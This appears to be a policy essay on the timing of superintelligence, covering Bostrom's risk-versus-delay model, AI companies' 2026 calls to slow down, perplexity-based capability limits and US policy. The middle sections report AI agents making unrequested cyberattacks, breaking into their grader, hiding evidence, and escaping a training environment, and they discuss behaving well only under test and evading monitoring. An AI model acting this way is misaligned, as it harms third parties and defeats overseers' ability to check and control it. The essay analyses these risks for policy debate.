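Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in an operation but will die before long without one. He objects to the comparison some critics make between AI development and Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home unharmed, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Bostrom weighs the risk of development against the deaths from delay, while Andreessen, who called preventable deaths from delay a form of murder, counted only those deaths.

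### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model has two options, launching immediately and never launching. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone, L0 the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, and L1 the life expectancy after a successful launch. Launching gives people more years on average if:

(1 − p) × L1 > L0

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, since the world's median age is a little over 30 and life expectancy at birth is about 73. For L1, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average. With these figures, launching beats never launching as long as p is below 97%.

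The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. But a high risk can be acceptable even if the life extension is unlikely. If a friendly superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of providing the 1,400 years, and people otherwise lived as long as they do now, the average remaining lifespan after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk would still be about 77%.

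Few people in this dispute want to give up superintelligence forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that never building it would be a great tragedy and that the real choice is between rushing and doing the job properly. The 97% figure has no bearing on that choice. A patient might accept a very dangerous operation if the only alternative were death, but would still wait a month for a much better surgeon.

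### What a year of waiting costs

As a simplified example, suppose 1% of people die each year and launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Each person then has an 80% chance of reaching the long life that follows a successful launch. If the launch happens in a year, 99% of people will still be alive, so each person's chance is 0.99 × (1 − p), where p is the risk at that time. That exceeds 80% if p is below about 19.2%, so waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety work lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

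Bostrom's model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. At that rate, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.75% of the world's population each year, because many people are young and unlikely to die soon. The model therefore gets the average remaining lifespan right but predicts about three times too many deaths in the next year, which makes short delays look much more harmful than they are.

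These deaths still matter a great deal. Amodei says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, yet he wants companies to slow down.

### How fast safety research works

Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, for example, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

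| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the optimal wait is longest when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the danger, and waiting is nearly useless if research is very slow.

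In the top row, the chance of extinction is 50% and research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year. The best policy in the model is still to launch at once, because a year's research would lower the risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people would die during that year. Many people would take this as a reason to look for better research methods or to reject the model's standard for comparing outcomes.

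The best wait also depends heavily on the death rate. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, lowering the death rate in Bostrom's formula from 2.5% to 1% lengthens the best wait from eight months to more than eight years. This calculation is rough because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it should stay near 1% for the next decade. Anyone who shares Bostrom's aim of saving existing people could therefore favour a much longer delay than his simple model gives.

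### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. Economists represent this with a discount rate, and Bostrom tries 3% a year. At that rate, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in today's terms, and a life of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%.

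Discounting also lengthens most of the waits, because centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost fully. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. When the improvement in people's lives is large enough, a higher discount rate favours launching sooner, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

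Bostrom also accounts for caution, since few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When he uses estimates from health economics to give each additional year somewhat less value than the one before, the best wait in the same example is 1.1 years. With a starting risk of 50%, it is 8.4 years. Even after that wait, the launch would carry a 21% chance of killing everyone.

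### When a pause does most good

In the fuller version of the model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a deliberate pause after that point. He expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can test it in controlled conditions and use it in their work. In his examples, they reduce the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about the first three and a half months, 25% for the following year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

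Suppose AGI is five years away and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. If an immediate launch would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. The best pause is 1.3 years if that chance is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. In the 50% case, the risk at launch would still be about 20%.

If people could also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best plan in many of Bostrom's examples would be to build it quickly and then pause, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 20%, for example, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

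The case for hurrying depends on rapid safety progress when AGI arrives, which Bostrom assumes but does not measure. Lifland, responding to Amodei's proposals, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown. If he is right, developers who rushed to reach AGI would still have most of the safety work to do.

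They would also have to stop once they got there. Bostrom says that nobody can tell which developer is ahead, and that the leader's advantage is only a few months. A leader that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead. In the model, a starting risk of 50% stays at 50% if developers rush and then fail to pause, but falls to about 26% if they complete the full pause. The slogan's advice to rush is therefore dangerous unless someone has already arranged the pause.

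Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Even this limited agreement would require governments to prepare before AGI arrived.

### Whether anyone can know the risk

The calculations so far treat p as known, but experts disagree widely about it. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% and warns that the answers may come too late. The best launch date also depends on how quickly research reduces the risk, and that rate is no better known than the risk itself. Someone who accepted both Irving's estimate and Bostrom's aim should wait more than nine years if research reduced the risk by 10% a year, but launch immediately if it reduced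 the risk by 1% a year.

Bostrom partly addresses this problem by adding safety tests. Developers begin by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They run a test each time their work has cut the danger by another fifth. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone fails a test 20% of the time, so a few passes reveal little about whether the risk is 10% or 20%. The tests are better at identifying extremely dangerous systems.

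With tests, developers should launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In the example with AGI five years away and 5% yearly progress, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another example, testing shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure, and companies in a close race might not be. The method would also fail if a system behaved well only during tests.

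### What the model leaves out

Superintelligence could produce an outcome worse than extinction. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, one commenter described a world where a few powerful people control AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another answered that nobody would need human servants once machines worked better. The first replied that powerful people may want to dominate others even without any economic gain.

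The model gives extinction a value of zero, so it cannot represent a future worse than extinction, such as one of servitude. If 1,400 years of servitude were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of servitude risk would count twice as much as a point of extinction risk. Even a modest chance of servitude could therefore justify a longer wait.

Another objection in that discussion was that ordinary medical research or narrower kinds of AI might give people long lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would lengthen the best delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. He calculates what would happen if the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as AGI existed. With AGI five years away, 5% yearly progress and the same 3% discount rate, the best pause would grow from 2.2 to 7.4 years for a starting risk of 80%, but only from nine months to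 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20%. The death rate matters less here than in the simple model because most of the safety progress comes early and discounting still makes people impatient.

Bostrom replied to his critics that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI might speed it up before superintelligence exists. He took this as another reason to pause late. It is also a reason to spend more on longevity research now, which would save lives whether or not anyone paused AI.

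### Existing people and future generations

The assumption that only people now alive count shortens the delay more than any other. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who might live later count too, so extinction is far worse than eight billion individual deaths because it also prevents every later generation.

Bostrom had worked out the impersonal case in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He calculated that the accessible universe could support so many people that even a short delay in settling it would prevent an immense number of lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay uses up only a tiny part of that time, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million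 years.

Such a long wait makes sense only if humanity is safe in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AGI against other dangers that could destroy civilisation while people wait. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise humanity's chance of survival only as much as another year of those other dangers would lower it. The simplified calculations below combine this rule with Bostrom's formula, and all assume a starting risk of 20% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

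| Whose lives count | What a year of waiting costs | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of them die | 19% | 8 months |
| People alive now, with a more realistic death rate | 1% of them die | 8% | 8.6 years |
| All future generations | A 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe | 1% | 29 years |

People can therefore agree about the danger of AI and the speed of research and still disagree by decades about when to launch.

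Jan Kulveit, an early critic in the LessWrong discussion, objected that even existing people want more than a long and pleasant life, since they also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Another commenter thought the model's assumptions nearly determined its answer. Bostrom replied that he was working out what the person-affecting view implies, not defending it as correct, and that it might be one part of a more plausible morality. He also observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

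He is right about government spending, but someone can care more about living people without being indifferent to extinction. The comparison with surgery hides this difference, because a patient who dies on the operating table leaves behind children and friends, while nobody would survive a failed launch of superintelligence.

Bostrom also points out that, among people alive today, those who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore want to launch sooner than his main calculations suggest. This is a fair challenge to supporters of a long pause, many of whom are young and healthy enough to outlive it. But wanting to live longer does not mean agreeing to risk everyone else's life, and an old person may care more about a grandchild's safety than about their own survival.

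### Wealth without longer lives

The economist Charles Jones asked a related question about wealth in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). He imagined AI that made the economy grow by 10% a year but carried a 1% chance of extinction each year, and asked how long people should keep it running. He assumed that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year.

How long to run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the best choice is to run it for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. Under another common assumption, extra money loses its value faster and well-being has an upper limit. The best choice is then to stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

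Jones argued in 2016 that it can be right to slow growth or direct invention towards saving lives, because people will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. But in his 2024 model, people accept much more risk if AI also lowers the death rate. This makes the case for speed much stronger if superintelligence cures ageing than if it only makes people rich, so an investor's forecast of enormous profits gives the public little reason to accept a risk of extinction.

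### Pauses that never end

Short pauses do well in Bostrom's model, but he warns that real ones could do harm. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another when they need it. If it exempts national security, research may move from companies to the military. He is relatively favourable to a pause in which the leading developer spends its head start on safety work, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, and a strictly enforced global ban could become permanent because nobody outside it could continue development.

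Bostrom compares one way the launch could be repeatedly postponed to a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might decide to wait a little longer, even if each of them had consistent preferences. People who are neither very old nor very ill have more to gain from waiting, and by the time those in charge grow old, younger people with the same reason to wait may have replaced them.

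wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives a financial reason to fear that a pause would not end. In this LessWrong essay of 30 November, the pseudonymous writer argues that AI progress depends on computing getting cheaper, which happens slowly, and on growing investment, which can disappear quickly. Investors follow momentum, and the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, showed how easily they take fright. A pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period without much money or progress, and humanity might lose its best chance of building superintelligence.

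A pause does endanger investment, but the argument better supports predicting a long delay than a permanent loss. AI research recovered from funding collapses in the 1970s and late 1980s. If a pause cut spending on computing to a hundredth of its present level, and the price of computing halved every two years, the smaller budget would buy as much computing power as today's spending does after about 13 years, or sooner if researchers also found more efficient methods. At the current death rate, about 800 million people would die in those 13 years. On Bostrom's person-affecting standard, this would be a very great loss, but by the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste" even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify the delay.

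Three weeks earlier, Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, had rejected the fear that a halt would become permanent. She compared it to being on fire and refusing to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. She argued that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters think. The analogy works only if the danger is already obvious, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Her second argument is stronger, because the knowledge and incentives to build superintelligence would survive a halt.

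A pause can also give investors less reason to leave. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company stops training stronger models but resumes if its competitors don't follow. It moves its researchers to alignment and existing products, so it can still earn money. Investors would have even more reason to stay during the late pause that Bostrom favours, because the company would already have built AGI and be testing it before release. The lost-chance argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended halt now than against a short pause at that stage.

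## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow their own progress

In January 2026 Dario Amodei published a 38-page essay that described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He warned that AI could do civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly. But according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible at the time, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

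On 12 September he called for one. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* asks companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them. It appeared at the end of a week in which some Anthropic employees had warned that the present course could lead to human extinction.

### What changed between January and September

Amodei gives two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors. He says this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces.

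The other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A large group of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the system grading their work. Puel adds that they organised themselves and hid evidence of their actions. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

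Amodei thinks people should take little comfort from this. He argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers never intended. It is much weaker evidence for the six-to-twelve-month timeline, which is Amodei's own forecast. It also bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that small failures will not give enough warning, since this one led the head of a leading company to change his position within weeks.

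Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

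This is close to Bostrom's argument for pausing late. It is persuasive about laboratory research, but less so about the other things a slowdown requires, such as laws, inspectors and agreements between companies. These take years to arrange and do not depend on having an advanced model to study. If governments had begun on them in 2023, Amodei would not have had to propose them from scratch in 2026. The argument can also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Amodei avoids that conclusion only because he thinks the critical levels are now near.

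### Evaluators, democracies, then everyone

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says people need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
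3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step is harder because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

The evaluators matter because the 2023 letter gave companies no way to check on one another. They could also see what the chips are computing, which inspectors of data centres cannot. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But when the US Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, it found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses and had not made the bank fix them fast enough. Evaluators who cannot give orders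 might do no better, and a company that lets them in voluntarily can ask them to leave.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for all three and said it would expect them to change if companies agreed to slow down.

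### What the rivals agreed to

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed the essay on the day it appeared, Puel reports. OpenAI's later *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for shared international standards and common ways of measuring AI and reporting incidents. But the first goal it lists is "building an automated AI researcher" and working with it on alignment, while finding ways for people to stay involved in self-improvement. Amodei's first reason concerns exactly this kind of system. OpenAI can answer that it needs an automated researcher to solve alignment in time, but that would require controlling the researcher before alignment is solved.

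Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. Employees had acted before their employers did, and the earlier calls Constantin lists include one from July in which 1,134 people at OpenAI and other companies took part.

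These endorsements depend on other companies slowing down too. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and Amodei says developers could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage. Both describe a situation in which each company's best move is to do what the others do. Until someone arranges a coordinated slowdown, a company gives up little by promising to join one.

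### A legal wait before AI improves AI

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, so that the process never runs entirely by itself, and would pace frontier development more generally. Congress might listen, because Democrats, whose leaders want a bill on AI, will take control of both houses in January, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

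The speed limit, the most concrete of the five, would require a company that finished a new frontier model to wait before using it to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

How much this would slow a company depends on how quickly each of its models follows the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 120 days to produce a new model with the previous one's help and makes no progress on the next model during the wait.

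| Wait before the new model may help | New models a year if each takes 120 days | Most new models a year, however fast the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | No limit |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 4 |

Companies would keep working during the wait, using older models and human researchers, so the slowdown would be smaller than the middle column suggests. The wait's more useful effect, shown in the last column, is to prevent a series of models that each produce a better one within days. A fixed wait hardly matters while development is slow. A 90-day wait would give people time to examine each new system, but a 14-day wait would still allow a new one every two weeks.

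Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January. Parekh counts this as a delay of at least six weeks. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outside evaluators have begun work at the company.

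Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. These are reasons not to want a halt, but they don't show that one is infeasible, and the first would be much weaker if the authoritarian states stopped as well. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. Since he believes a company can stop, he must mean that a worldwide halt is infeasible.

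He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they are willing to hold them back. He therefore rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He remains close to a determinist about whether AI arrives, but not about the form it takes.

### Perplexity as a speedometer

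A limit on capability needs a number that inspectors can measure. OpenAI's proposal uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company's chief scientist had recommended a week earlier. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that developers then use other methods to harness the result. If he is right, perplexity should track the source of new abilities, including those nobody has thought to test.

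A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To score it, developers take a text the model has not seen and look at the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = exp(loss)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. If the tokens in a two-token text get probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss and perplexity.

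Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between about 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, but he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

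By the definitions used earlier, this is a conditional pause rather than pacing, because a company at the limit would have to stop until it met the condition. It also resembles the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and they leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

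Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty. The 2023 letter also included no way to check compliance, but this time a leading company is proposing the limit and has published its own scores.

A limit on perplexity does have one clear advantage over a limit on chips. It would account for better methods automatically, whereas a chip limit has to be tightened as methods improve. An employee of METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, made this point in a comment collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural basis for limits and hoped that other companies would publish their scores.

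Those scores are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 1. If the other splits it into 150, its loss per token is 0.67, and it would already have crossed a limit set at 0.7. Regulators could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to test every model on the same text and keep that text out of the training data.

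### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit based on perplexity alone would mislead people in three ways.

Perplexity measures a model only as it stands after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Most of what makes a model useful, and much of what makes it dangerous, can come from this second stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining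 loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which made it look more advanced, but it scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between the losses of those two models would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

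The first objection has independent support. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's scores as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved enormously in that time, so nearly all of the gains must have come from training after pretraining. A perplexity limit adopted in 2023 would therefore have captured almost none of the progress made while AI systems learned to reason and act as agents.

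Kaplan's company has an interest in this argument, because a crude limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic's models before OpenAI's. That does not affect his figures, which concern OpenAI's models. He and Pachocki also disagree less than it seems. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", while Kaplan wants to keep perplexity and add three more: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures would be harder to cheat than one, but they would also give companies more to argue about when the measures conflicted, as they did for GPT-4.5 and o3.

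### Regulatory capture, liability and motive

When the largest companies in an industry ask for rules, critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself, usually by keeping out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

The suspicion is reasonable in general. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, and a cartel would want leading developers to agree to improve their products more slowly. But the details of the proposals fit the accusation less well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei instead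 asks for a federal law that states can exceed in most areas, and for companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation.

A ceiling like OpenAI's would also be an odd way to protect incumbents, since the leading company would reach it first. Regulatory capture could still happen through the details, for instance if the companies chose the evaluators or decided what counted as passing.

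Some opponents of regulation think liability is enough. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree, and Mowshowitz says the incentives are misaligned. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits gives it good reason to prevent harms it could pay for, but little additional reason to prevent one that would bankrupt it several times over, and the victims of an extinction could not sue.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has questioned the companies' motives. There is some reason for doubt. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and Parekh notes that they rose by about 8% on the morning it announced its delay, after falling below their original price the week before. But the rise is also consistent with an honest motive, since shareholders lose money too if a company's product attacks strangers. OpenAI gave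 competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its scores. A better test of the companies' sincerity than any announcement will be whether they support a binding law that would stop them from releasing something profitable.

### Too slow for some, too fast for others

Ravi Kumar S, the head of the technology services company Cognizant, opposes any slowdown and has criticized pacing in *TIME*. Opponents like him can cite Amodei's own belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If pacing postponed those cures by a year, a great many people who might have lived would die. This is the strongest argument against Amodei, and by Carlsmith's reckoning those deaths would outweigh the benefit of a year's delay that reduced the danger from AI by only a small fraction of a percentage point. Amodei expects a year to reduce the danger by far more, but he gives no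 estimate, so readers have to take the size of the benefit on trust.

Many of the people most worried about AI think pacing is too weak. Mowshowitz supports the five principles but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He objects especially to Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of leading the market so that competitors copy its safety practices. Amodei says this works partly because he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies soon take an interest. He also admits that leading the field speeds it up. Mowshowitz therefore sees one race to better practices and another to superintelligence, and thinks Anthropic's best practices are too poor to justify the second.

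In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) judges the company by its conduct and infers a different plan: to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then complete the rush to superintelligence. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then. Bostrom recommended nearly the same plan, but it needs a pause far longer than a month's lead would allow. CA23 also credits Anthropic with probably improving some competitors' safety practices, so the race to the top has some basis, though it has not been shown to outpace the race to build more capable AI.

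The writer Venkatesh Rao argues that accelerationists ought to want pacing. Those who care about how far technology gets, and not only how fast it is moving this year, have at least one good reason to agree, because frightened governments tend to restrict technologies for a long time. American utilities ordered hardly any new nuclear reactors for decades after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although rising costs had already begun to deter them. Suppose that unrestrained development carried a 20% chance of an accident that led governments to ban frontier AI for ten years. The ban would set progress back two years on average, so an accelerationist should be willing to accept a slowdown that delayed progress by one year and removed the danger.

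Those numbers are invented, and an accelerationist could choose others. Verdon has a further reason to refuse, because he fears concentrated power and a few companies agreeing with governments on how fast everyone may go would come close to that. Accelerationists who rest their case on the record of growth, as Buterin does, have less excuse for refusing, because growth can continue only if we avoid the accidents that would end it.

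### Whether the companies have slowed down

Both leading companies have paused some of their work. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped the closed environment in which it was being trained, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks long.

These interruptions are short, and developers keep improving their methods during them. At the rate Carlsmith cites, six weeks of improvement would let the same chips do the work of about 13% more chips by the time training began. Anthropic's next model may arrive later and be somewhat stronger as a result.

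The published figures do not show a slowdown either. Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, that the leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was huge, and that OpenAI's next, unreleased model is better still. He concludes that progress is speeding up and will probably continue to. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an accident of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Even so, the scores give no sign that the industry is holding back. By early December the companies had asked for a slower pace and begun to measure it, but they had not yet slowed down.

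An accelerationist could take this as proof that the companies don't control the pace of AI progress, since the people in charge of the leading laboratories say they want to slow down and still speed up. Amodei and Altman both name competition as the reason. But competition pushes each company to continue only because the others are free to do so. The companies are behaving as one would expect if each preferred a slower race but none could arrange it alone. People have got out of such situations before, as bank depositors did when the government insured their money.

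The call is stronger evidence against the claim that rapid development expresses the spirit of the age. Defenders of that claim could discount opinion polls by pointing to what the people building AI do. Now more than a thousand of those people, along with the heads of leading companies, have said that they would rather go more slowly. They still build quickly, but that is weak evidence that rapid development should continue when they are asking for help to slow down.

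Amodei's change of mind is instructive for the same reason. In January he believed a slowdown was impossible because others would not join one. By the end of November, his main American competitor was proposing limits of its own and his company had postponed training a model. His January view rested on a prediction about how people would behave, not on a law of technology, and some people, including Amodei himself, behaved differently.

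## The United States government's refusal to slow down, and the race with China

Amodei's plan needs the American government because only it can exempt companies from competition law, require a wait between models and negotiate with China. But President Trump's administration had spent the previous twenty months removing restrictions on AI. Its main argument for this is that China will take the lead if the United States holds back.

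### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order put no limit on what they could build. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he told officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

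Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and advised governments to ask who would benefit when large established companies requested safety rules. About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

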